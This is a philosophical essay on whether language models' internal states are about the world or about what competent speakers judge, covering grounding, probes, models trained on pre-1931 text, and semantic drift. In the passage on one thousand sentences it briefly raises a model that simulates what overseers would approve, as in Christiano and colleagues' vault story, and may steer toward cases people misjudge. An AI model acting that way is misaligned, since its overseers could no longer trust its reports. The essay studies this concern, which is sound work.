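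But this answer doesn't show that the state is tied to the trees rather than to the botanists' shared opinion, which also lies behind all those sentences. Only cases in which the botanists are wrong and the state is right could distinguish the two, and premise 2 rules out such cases by saying that the state follows the botanists' verdict. This argument therefore supports premise 3 less the more closely a state fits premise 2.

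Fodor's earlier theory seems to give the wrong answer too. On a dark night a horse may make someone think "cow". Fodor said that the thought is still about cows, since horses have this effect only because cows do, and cows would have it whether or not horses did. In the model's case, elms affect the state only because sentences about elms do. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the state is about the sentences. Fodor could reply that sentences about elms are too varied to count as one cause. We would then have to look for the cause in what the sentences have in common, which includes the botanists' opinion as well as the trees.

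Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss a version of a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised for older AI systems in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to a dog or a tree. A text-trained model works with vectors instead of dictionary entries, but it also seems to move from one set of marks to another without reaching what they stand for.

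Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera would not be enough to connect a model's states to the world. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of their recordings. It would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. But these would still be connections between parts of a recording, and the network would never have dealt with a football. If we need a reason to think that a text-trained model's state is about elms and not sentences, we need the same kind of reason to think that the new network's state is about footballs and not recordings. The long causal chain between text and the world can't be what sets text apart, since human vision also depends on one.

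### The answer from function

The published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Their example is neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution kept these neurons because information about edges was useful to animals, so it is an error when one fires and no edge is present.

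Appealing to a state's function is meant to solve the problem of distance. A frog's neural state carries information about light as well as flies, but frogs survived by catching flies, and a shadow that produced the same pattern of light would not have fed them.

A text-trained model can plausibly meet the condition about causes. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a blog post about the paper that text "bears the world's imprint" because the people who write it live in the world. People also rely on books and diagrams to think about quarks and ancient cities. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accepts that causal theorists can give this kind of explanation, but points out that they must still explain how the connection is preserved from perceivers to speakers to texts to statistical training without "washing out".

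Some evidence suggests that a good deal of information does survive. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) in which GPT-3, an early text-trained model, was given a few colour words together with the numbers that computer screens use for those colours, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. It then did well at producing numbers for other colour words. The way people write about colours evidently preserves much of how the colours are related. But we would expect the same result from a model that represented only how people use colour words, since those uses are related in the same way.

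The condition about function is harder to meet, because the initial training aims at predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns later training, in which developers reward a chatbot for answers that people prefer. If people are asked to prefer accurate answers, states that help to produce such answers will persist because of the information they carry about the world. The condition requires only that these states have the function of being right about the world, so a model can meet it and still make mistakes.

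The difficulty is that people reward the answers they believe to be accurate. If the people judging a chatbot's answers share a mistaken view about arthritis, they will approve an answer that repeats the mistake but not a correct one. A frog that snaps at a shadow goes hungry, but a model that repeats its judges' mistake suffers no comparable penalty. This kind of selection therefore favours states that follow the judges' verdict, even when it is wrong.

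A defender could reply that the judges usually approve of an answer because it is true, so the truth still explains why the state persisted. That is reasonable, but the judges' beliefs also explain it, and they explain more cases. The developers' intentions might decide between the two explanations. Millière and Buckner allow that designers may give an artificial system's states their function, and developers presumably want true answers even when the judges can't recognise them. The model's states would then owe their content to people outside it, as a fuel gauge's readings do. The defender could also appeal to training on problems that a program can check, since whether code runs doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. This kind of training could give a model states about code or arithmetic, but it would do little to give it states about elms.

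### A model that learned a board game

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes give a state the right function without any later training. People can describe the same situation in countless ways. A network would need far more capacity to memorise every description than to represent the situation compactly, so training should favour the compact representation.

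Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Li and colleagues (2023) found internal states that corresponded to the position on the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then identified directions in the network's vectors for "mine", "yours" and "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the network was using these states. Later work, which Millière and Buckner summarise, suggests that it relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent method. Its representation of the board may therefore have been patchy, but it still had one.

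The example has a different weakness when applied to the argument from competent speech. Whether a move is legal depends on the real position, so the transcripts contain nothing like a false belief about the board. An internal state that tracked the real position would give the same predictions as one that tracked what the players believed the position to be.

If Othello-GPT had been trained on transcripts from people who play without a board and sometimes misremember where the pieces are, it would need to represent what the players remember in order to predict their moves. It might also represent the real position, because what people misremember depends partly on what was there. Human writing about arthritis is more like these transcripts than the ones Othello-GPT learned from. A text-trained model could well represent both the disease and people's opinions about it, so we couldn't assume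 that a probe had found the representation of the disease.

Experiments on a network can't answer this without a prior standard for what counts as an error. Millière and Buckner show how such a standard would work for grammar. A model that continues a singular subject with a plural verb has made a mistake. A researcher can check whether the internal state for number is "plural" at that point, change it to "singular" and see whether the model then produces the right verb. If so, the state probably misrepresented the subject. For arthritis, changing the state might change the model's answer about the thigh, but the result would be the same whether the state had misrepresented the disease or correctly represented what some patients say.

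In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest a possibility that neither reading allows for: the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike ours. A state might respond to a mixture of what is true, what reference books say and what confident writers tend to mention together, because that mixture was useful for prediction. Premise 3 would then be false even if the state followed botanists' verdicts closely, since its content wouldn't match that of any sentence botanists judge.

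Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that organisms connect to the world by encountering things that matter to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but doesn't create it. On that view, premise 3 fails for every text-trained model, whatever its internal states are like. Leighton, by contrast, holds that people's practice of using, correcting and relying on sentences is enough to give those sentences content. This would support attributing content to a model's outputs more than to its internal states, because people don't use the internal states in conversation.

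### "He believes it" and "it is so"

If a state takes its content from the sentence that speakers judge, the network should treat "arthritis can occur in the thigh" differently from "he believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh", because the second can be true when the first is false. Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested whether models distinguish such sentences. In some questions, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false. Models did much worse when the belief was false than when it was true, often because they corrected the user instead of answering. They did better when the false belief belonged to a third person. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are no longer current, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

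This result appears to count against the metalinguistic reading, although at first it looks like support because the models seem unable to separate the world from people's opinions about it. The models were asked about somebody's opinion, and facts about the world led them to answer wrongly. If their states were only about what people think, we might expect questions about what somebody thinks to be easy for them.

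This is weak evidence, because developers train chatbots to correct false claims, and a model may represent the user's belief accurately and still produce a correction. This training would also explain why the models did better with third persons, since there is less point in correcting someone who isn't in the conversation.

A probe would give more direct evidence. A researcher could fit it on plain claims, have the model read a short story about Burge's patient, and then apply the probe to reports of belief.

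| Sentence | True or false | State that follows the whole sentence | State that ignores "he believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis can occur in the knee | True | High | High |
| Arthritis can occur in the thigh | False | Low | Low |
| He believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh | True | High | Low |
| He believes that arthritis can occur only in the joints | False | Low | High |

If a state failed on the last two sentences, it could hardly take its content from the whole sentence that speakers judge. Passing the test would meet a minimum requirement for premise 3, but it wouldn't show whether the state followed the truth or the doctors' verdict, because doctors who had read the story would also judge all four sentences correctly.

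### One thousand sentences

The usual way of assessing a probe almost completely hides the difference between what is true and what competent speakers judge to be true. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences and knows which are true. Competent speakers are right about 950 of them and wrong about 50.

| | Score on the 950 | Score on the 50 | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that always follows the truth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
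| State that always follows the verdict | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| State that follows the truth but makes random errors 5% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A perfect simulator of competent speakers and a slightly unreliable translator of the truth both score 95% overall. Of the 50 sentences that speakers get wrong, the simulator gets none right and the translator gets about 47.

Real probes make random errors whatever they follow. If speakers are right about a share $q$ of the sentences, and a state that follows their verdict departs from it at random with probability $e$, then

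$$\text{accuracy against truth} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $e = 0.1$, this comes to 86%. A state that followed the truth with the same rate of random error would score 90%. A researcher who knew the error rate in advance could tell 86% from 90% with a large enough sample. Normally the researcher has to estimate the error rate from the same scores, and a state that followed the truth with a 14% error rate would also score 86%.

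The scores become misleading if the labels come from the speakers themselves, as they usually do. The researcher then has the wrong label for all 50 sentences that speakers misjudge. The state that always follows the verdict scores 100% and the one that always follows the truth scores 95%, so a researcher who chooses the probe with the higher score would choose the simulator.

Suppose the researcher finds out which sentences the speakers are wrong about, and the state gets every one of them wrong. This shows that the state follows the speakers' opinions, but it doesn't show what the state is about. A patient who believes whatever doctors tell him would also be wrong about those 50 sentences and right about the other 950. We would say that he has 50 false beliefs about diseases rather than 1,000 true beliefs about doctors. A model's state could likewise be about arthritis and be wrong whenever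 doctors are.

If premise 3 holds, the deference proposal can remove part of the contrast between representing the world and representing what people say, because a state that follows the verdict can be about the same thing as a state that follows the truth. The two states would still differ in reliability. In Christiano and colleagues' story about the vault, learning that the human simulator's answers were about the diamond would not help the people, since the answers would be no more reliable. An average of 95% also understates the danger, because a system that searches for results people will approve of may be led towards the cases that people get wrong.

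### Facts that usage settles

The truth of some sentences depends mostly on how their words are used, which leaves little room for a verdict to differ from the truth. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" for the solar system. Under this definition, a planet has to orbit the sun, be massive enough for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto doesn't meet the last requirement. A model that accurately represented how astronomers have used "planet" since the vote, along with a few uncontroversial facts about Pluto, would have enough information to judge that "Pluto is a planet" is false in their sense of the word.

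Astronomers voted in 2006 on what the word "planet" would require, and Pluto's surroundings then determined whether "Pluto is a planet" was true. The vote didn't change Pluto, which astronomers already knew shared its part of the solar system with many other bodies. Because the facts determine whether a body meets the definition, astronomers' verdicts mostly match the truth but can still be wrong, for example about whether a newly discovered body is nearly round. A vote also couldn't settle which of two dwarf planets is wider. Many astronomers thought Eris was wider than Pluto until a spacecraft's measurements in 2015 showed that Pluto was slightly wider.

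In the philosophical dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003), a character says she might defer to chemists about what makes something water, and to social norms about what makes something a sofa or a pre-cooked deli meat. If everyone began to count cold pizza as a pre-cooked deli meat, it is hard to see what mistake they would be making. But Burge's story of the man who doubted that sofas were for sitting on shows that even furniture can turn out to be different from what everyone supposes. Usage settles only the questions that would remain open even if we knew all the facts about the object.

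A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and it would stop being money if they all stopped accepting it. People's attitudes therefore help make the note money, as well as fixing what the word "money" means, whereas for planets they only fix the meaning of the word. A state that accurately represented those attitudes would represent most of what makes the note money. But the relevant attitudes are those of shoppers and shopkeepers, and an economist could still be mistaken about them.

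These cases are exceptions. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) proposes a consensus theory of truth for language models, but the example of "planet" gives no reason to think that agreement could determine Pluto's width or whether a patient's knee is inflamed.

### How wrong could competent speakers be?

Speakers were stipulated to be right about 95% of the 1,000 sentences. One of Davidson's best-known arguments gives some reason to think that the figure couldn't be very low. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he describes two people watching a ketch. One of them says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. Perhaps the speaker has misjudged the mast's position, or perhaps he sees it clearly and uses "yawl" for the boats that his companion calls ketches. She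 has to work out what he believes and what he means at the same time, and she can do so only by assuming that he is right about most other things.

Davidson called this the principle of charity. He thought it was unavoidable, because an interpreter who took a speaker to be wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think she had understood his words. If a translator reports that the people of some island think elms are small, furry and fond of milk, she has probably mistranslated their word for cats.

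The principle strengthens the argument from competent speech. If speakers were wrong about 950 of the 1,000 sentences, we would have good reason to think we had misinterpreted the sentences. So if a state follows the verdicts of competent speakers over a wide range of ordinary subjects, it should be right about the world most of the time. Speakers have to be mostly right for their words to have the meanings they do, so their accuracy isn't luck.

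The principle of charity applies to a speaker's beliefs as a whole, not to each subject or word. Luke still seems to be talking about Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is false. Speakers can also be right about many obvious things, such as that knees bend and arthritis hurts, while being badly wrong about what causes arthritis. There is no agreed way to count beliefs, so it is also unclear what it means for most of them to be true. People who ask a model for help usually want to know about less obvious things. The questions they most want answered are often the ones on which experts have the least evidence, and the principle gives no assurance that a model is right about those.

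It is also unclear how to apply the principle of charity to the model's own state. An interpreter who only wanted to make the state right as often as possible should say that it represents what speakers accept. Because the state always follows their verdict, it would then be right about all 1,000 sentences, but it would be right about only 950 if it represented the world. In that case, charity would count against premise 3.

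By the same reasoning, the patient who believes everything his doctors say would have beliefs only about doctors, so the reasoning must be wrong somewhere. Davidson asked interpreters to make the best overall sense of a person, which isn't the same as maximising the number of true beliefs. He also thought that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it, as long as speaker and interpreter can both respond to that cause. The two people watching the boat can both point at it, but a text-trained model and its interpreter have access to only one thing in common, the text.

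## Where competent speakers are wrong, divided or silent

Davidson's principle of charity allows experts to be badly wrong about one subject while they are right about most others. Doctors were once wrong in this way about peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine (the duodenum). Scientists thought stress and lifestyle were the major causes, according to *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018). In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren studied 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in all of them. They published in 1984, but *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) dates general acceptance of a bacterial cause to after 1994. Treatment that kills the bacterium can heal ulcers and stop them from coming back, according to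 *The Helicobacter pylori AI-Clinician* (2024).

Suppose a researcher trained a model on medical writing from before 1980 and found an internal state that matched doctors' verdicts perfectly. The state would have a high value for "stress is the main cause of peptic ulcers". We would naturally call this a mistake about ulcers, but it is one only if the state is about ulcers. If the state meant "doctors blame stress for ulcers", it would be correct. So we can't consistently say both that the model was wrong about ulcers and that it represented only medical opinion.

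This doesn't prove that the state is about ulcers, because a defender of the metalinguistic reading can withdraw the complaint and say that the state was right about doctors all along. The doctors' own case is clearer, because they came to think they had been wrong about the disease they had been treating, and "ulcer" referred to the same sores before and after they changed their minds. Doctors could see those sores during operations and used the word for sores of that kind, whatever caused them. If "ulcer" had meant "stomach sore caused by stress", most of Marshall and Warren's patients would never have had one.

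Other shared errors leave a word with nothing to refer to. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They had no samples of it, because it doesn't exist. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) notes that writers of the time treated "phlogiston" and "ether" like any other scientific terms, whereas a model trained on modern text would place them far from other scientific terms. A model trained only on the old texts would presumably keep them together. Its internal states might then, as an externalist would expect, give no sign that "ulcer" refers to something and "phlogiston" doesn't.

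### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers have recently trained language models only on text from before an early cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. The maker of a third, *GPT-1905*, says that it has information about Planck's early work but none about special relativity.

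A cheaper method is to ask a modern model to write as if it lived in the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the texts contained disclaimers, such as the writer being unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Modern models also tend to rate old prose as too improbable. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, some did worse than chance at picking the authentic ending of a passage because they rated a modern ending as more probable. The raw version of talkie came first in this part of the test.

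To find out how dated models respond to later events, both teams measured surprise. They gave the model a short description of an event and calculated

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole description. A description of 100 bytes with a probability of $2^{-120}$ scores 1.2. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For the dated models, surprise began to rise around the cut-off date and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, which was steepest for events of the 1950s and 1960s.

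Part of the rise may come from vocabulary, since a description of an event in 1995 often contains words that nobody used in 1913. High surprise also doesn't show that a model's training text contradicts the event. TypewriterLM's training text gives no reason to expect the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, but it contains no shared opinion that the country would never exist. Speakers were silent on that question, whereas the doctors of 1980 held a wrong opinion about ulcers.

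Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give their dates. The table shows how often three of the chatbots gave the correct year and some correct information that wasn't already in the question.

| | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The contrast for talkie is impressive. The other two models' low figures after the cut-off mean less, because those models seldom succeed even with events they could have read about. Some later knowledge also got into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, one about Czechoslovakia and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. Talkie's output includes details of the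 Second World War and the United Nations. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* describes training on period text as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but that guarantee depends on the texts being dated correctly.

Models trained only on text up to a given date could help a researcher find sentences that experts get wrong. A 1930 cut-off would give her almost a century of corrections, though sentences about ulcers would need a later one, perhaps 1980. She could fit a probe on sentences that people accepted both then and now, and apply it to sentences on which opinion has since reversed. If the probe gave low values to the old mistakes, the model's state would be more accurate on those points than the experts of the day, perhaps because it reflected evidence that they had discounted. If it gave high values, we would learn only that the state depends on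 what people wrote.

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether dated models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but they report no results for this test. They did find that models trained on pre-1931 text can write very simple computer programs after seeing some examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function, which nobody had written down by 1930. This took only a small change, replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

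### Experts who disagree

Scientists disagree about whether fish feel pain. Fish have nerve endings that respond to injury, and injured fish often behave differently, for example by eating less. Some biologists consider this good evidence of pain. Others reply that pain in humans depends on the cerebral cortex, which fish lack, so the behaviour may involve no feeling.

If both groups use "pain" for an unpleasant experience, the word refers to the same thing for all of them and their disagreement is about fish. But some of them could be using it for the body's response to injury, felt or not, and then both sides might be right. We can check by avoiding the word and asking whether being hooked is unpleasant for a trout. Most of the disagreement would remain, so it is mainly about fish. Borderline cases aside, fish either have unpleasant experiences or they don't, so the question can have an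 answer even though experts disagree.

If 60 out of 100 experts are sure that fish feel pain and 40 are sure that they don't, a state that tracks expert opinion might have the value 0.6. It might have the same value if all 100 experts were 60% confident that fish feel pain. We can't tell from a probe reading of 0.6 whether the state represents the proportion of experts who believe the claim, their shared degree of confidence, or the strength of the evidence.

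Agreement among most experts is usually some evidence for their view, but how much depends on why they agree. If 50 out of 60 experts learned their view from the same textbook, they add little to what the textbook's author thought. Who counts as an expert can also be an open question, as it is for whether fish feel pain. Anglers have handled the most fish, neuroscientists know most about pain in mammals, and philosophers have thought longest about what would count as evidence of experience. To do better than a vote, a person or a model would have to weigh the experts' reasons, and would then no longer simply be deferring to them.

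### Facts that nobody wrote down

The fourth stair in someone's house creaks, and no text mentions it. The owner, a competent speaker, would say that it creaks if asked and would almost certainly be right, but a text-trained model has no access to that judgement. The words "stair" and "creaks" still refer, and a model's sentence about that stair can be true or false. The only difficulty is that nothing the model has read is evidence either way.

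A predictor can at best estimate how common creaking stairs are. If a third of old stairs creak, a state with the value 0.33 for each of them would be right on average but carry no information about this particular stair. Private facts, such as what Luke dreamed last night, are similar, except that only one person can give the verdict. Recent events are less of a problem for a chatbot that can search the web, but only once somebody has written about them.

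There are also facts that nobody could judge. At noon on some summer day in 1750, a particular elm had either an odd or an even number of leaves. No one counted them, and no one can now. The sentence "The number was odd" is still either true or false. On a theory that identified truth with what competent speakers would say, the sentence would be neither true nor false.

### "Here", "now" and "I"

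"Now" can't inherit its reference the way "Peano" might. If a model's "now" took its reference from a 1913 newspaper report that the king was "now in London", it would refer to a day in 1913. The model can learn the word's character from text, but not the time of its own utterance.

The time a sentence refers to isn't always obvious. When a caller hears "I'm not here now" on an answering machine, "now" refers to the time of the call, not the time of the recording. In *Will man ever fly around a moon?* (brontosaurusrex, 2026), a user asked talkie about flying round the moon. The answer began "No one anticipates the possibility of flying around the moon", which doesn't show whether the present tense refers to 2026 or 1930. If it refers to 2026, the sentence is plainly false, since astronauts first flew round the moon in 1968. If it refers to 1930, the sentence is closer to the truth, although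 Jules Verne had written a novel about such a flight some sixty years earlier.

The reference of "I" is harder to settle. On a photocopied letter, "I" refers to the person who wrote the letter, because the machine only copied her words. A model composes new sentences, so its "I" has no single earlier writer to refer to. It might refer to the network, to the assistant that the network portrays, or to nothing if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model isn't a speaker. Users can supply some of the missing context, as when one writes that it is Tuesday and she is in Leeds. This gives the model a day and a place for "now" and "here", which no amount of earlier text could have supplied.

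### New answers in old words

An open problem in mathematics uses words that mathematicians have already explained, but nobody has written down its answer. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of such problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 of his problems that were still open in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, or five if further attempts with larger budgets are counted.

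One of the five dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which get by with a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that $N$ can't be made too small, or more exactly that there is a fixed number $c > 0$ such that

$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n$$

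for every such set. According to Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra proved the opposite: however small a $c$ we choose, some set breaks the rule. It also refuted what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected about a problem on infinite graphs. A state that followed Erdős's opinion would have been wrong about both.

In August 2026, nobody knew a proof for any of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the latest published knowledge cut-off among the models it tested was June 2026, so the answers weren't in the training text. But GPT-6 Astra is not a pure text predictor, and in this test it could run code and search an archive of mathematics papers. The result shows that inherited words can express discoveries that no expert has made, but not that learning to predict text is enough to make them.

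Mathematics is also a favourable case, because the definitions and axioms that mathematicians have written down usually determine the answer, even when nobody knows it yet. A system can then work it out by reasoning alone. By contrast, a system might not have found the cause of ulcers from the textbooks of 1930, however long it reasoned, because somebody had to look in patients' stomachs.

Epoch AI checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step regardless of what any mathematician thinks of the result. But the model has to prove a statement written in Lean, and a person still has to decide whether that statement means what Erdős asked, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about earlier results of this kind. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems, reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had newly translated. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another project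 where the choice of meaning mattered. An AI system worked on a problem about "density", a word with more than one technical sense. It disproved the claim in one sense and proved it in another, and a third version remains open. So a proof checker can remove the need to defer to mathematicians about the answer, but people still rely on mathematicians' usage to establish what the question was.

What experts would say after seeing the proof or the bacteria is a good guide to the truth, and someone might even identify the two, but this doesn't help anyone predict the experts' verdict in advance. Text from 1980 records what doctors thought then, not what the evidence would lead them to think in 1994.

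### Everyone deferring to someone else

So far somebody in the community has been able to apply the word to things, even when they were wrong about the things. Imagine three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, none of whom can recognise an elm. Ana uses "elm" for whatever Ben uses it for, Ben follows Carla, and Carla follows Ana. If $E$ is the extension of each person's word, then

$$E_{\text{Ana}} = E_{\text{Ben}}, \qquad E_{\text{Ben}} = E_{\text{Carla}}, \qquad E_{\text{Carla}} = E_{\text{Ana}}$$

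These conditions are consistent, but they don't determine what the three words cover. They hold if all three cover elms, but also if all three cover beeches, teapots or nothing. If Carla stops following Ana and learns the word from elms, her word has an extension that doesn't depend on Ana's. By the first two conditions, Ben's word then has the same extension, and so does Ana's.

The three might instead have picked up the word years ago from a botanist who has since died. On Kripke's account they would still refer to elms, because the chain leads back to someone who had dealt with the trees, but no one would be left who could notice a mistake. Circular deference therefore threatens the accuracy of what they say about elms before it threatens their ability to refer to them.

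A text-trained model could take Carla's place. Ana asks Ben about a tree, Ben asks a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer trains the next version on what people like Ana write. For now, much of the training text comes from people who could tell elms from beeches, and they connect the chatbot's use of "elm" and "beech" to the trees. A model with a camera could even recognise the trees itself, though someone would first have to label the photographs used to train it.

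To see how much correction matters, let $a_t$ be the share of uses of "elm" that are correct after $t$ rounds of copying. In each round, a share $e$ of the correct uses goes wrong, and people who can check the trees put right a share $r$ of the wrong ones:

$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t)$$

If every use starts out correct, $e$ is 2% and nobody checks, only about 55% of uses are correct after 30 rounds, and the share keeps falling towards zero. If people fix 10% of the errors in each round ($r$ = 10%), the share never falls below $r/(r+e)$, or about 83%. The 2% and 10% are invented, but a modest number of people who can check the trees is enough to keep errors at a stable level and prevent a steady decline.

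### Changed meaning and lost accuracy

After 30 rounds without correction, almost half the trees that people call elms would be something else. People might have become bad at identifying elms, or "elm" might have come to cover more kinds of tree, much as "Madagascar" came to name an island, in which case many of those uses are no longer mistakes. One way to tell is to show people the difference between the trees. If they say "so that one wasn't an elm after all", they kept the old meaning but misapplied it. If they say that both are elms as they use the word, the meaning has probably changed.

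A word's referent and people's knowledge can change independently. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* notes that "fire engine" once referred to a steam engine. The phrase now refers to something else, and that change did not require anyone to forget what they knew about steam. Doctors became more accurate about ulcers, while the word kept its referent.

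Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, argue that if meaning depends on what a community does with its words, as Putnam and Burge held, then a technology that takes part in the community's writing can alter meaning. In the process they call recursive semantic normalization, a model produces a wording, people or institutions adopt it, and it becomes part of the language that others learn from. Unlike model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose the rarer kinds of text, this process can continue even if nobody trains another model.

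On Liapis and Panagopoulos's account, a model has no authority over usage, and output that people ignore changes nothing. An organisation that puts a model's phrase into a template can affect usage more than thousands of people who use the phrase once. Because so many people consult the same few models, their choices tend to move usage in the same direction. Liapis and Panagopoulos also distinguish reproducing a usage from transforming it. If a model suggests the phrase that people would have chosen anyway, usage stays as it was, although a machine now helps maintain it. To show that models have transformed a usage, researchers need to estimate how the language would have developed without them. The paper offers this as a framework and contains no new data.

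Most measurements so far are of how often people use words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific writing from before and after the release of ChatGPT and found that 9,353 of 71,993 words (13%) had changed significantly in frequency. New research topics account for some of these changes. To isolate the influence of models, the researchers also compared original texts with paraphrases written with a model's help, and looked for words that changed in the same way in both comparisons. Almost all of these were general words rather than technical terms.

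Something similar may be happening in speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its launch, while words it avoids did not become rarer. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate shift in unscripted speech but cautions that we can't observe what would have happened without the models. The shift may also be temporary, since "delve" peaked in scientific papers in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026).

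Technical terms, for which people rely most on experts, have hardly been affected, which is somewhat reassuring. But these counts couldn't detect a change of meaning. If writers began to use "arthritis" for sore muscles as often as they stopped using it for gout, its frequency would stay the same. Researchers could find such a change only by examining what people apply the word to, and a loss of accuracy only by comparing those uses with the state of patients' joints.

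| Case | Do the words still refer? | Is the verdict a guide to the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers before the 1980s | Yes | Misleading about the cause, good on much else |
| Phlogiston | No | Misleading |
| Pain in fish | Yes, if both sides mean the same by "pain" | There is no single verdict, and a majority is limited evidence |
| The creaking stair | Yes | The owner's is, but a model can only guess at it |
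| The number of leaves in 1750 | Yes | There is no verdict |
| "Here", "now" and "I" | Only given an occasion of use | Only once the occasion is known |
| An open problem in mathematics | Yes | Not reliably, until there is a proof |
| A circle with nobody who can check | Only through the word's history | Less and less, as errors build up |
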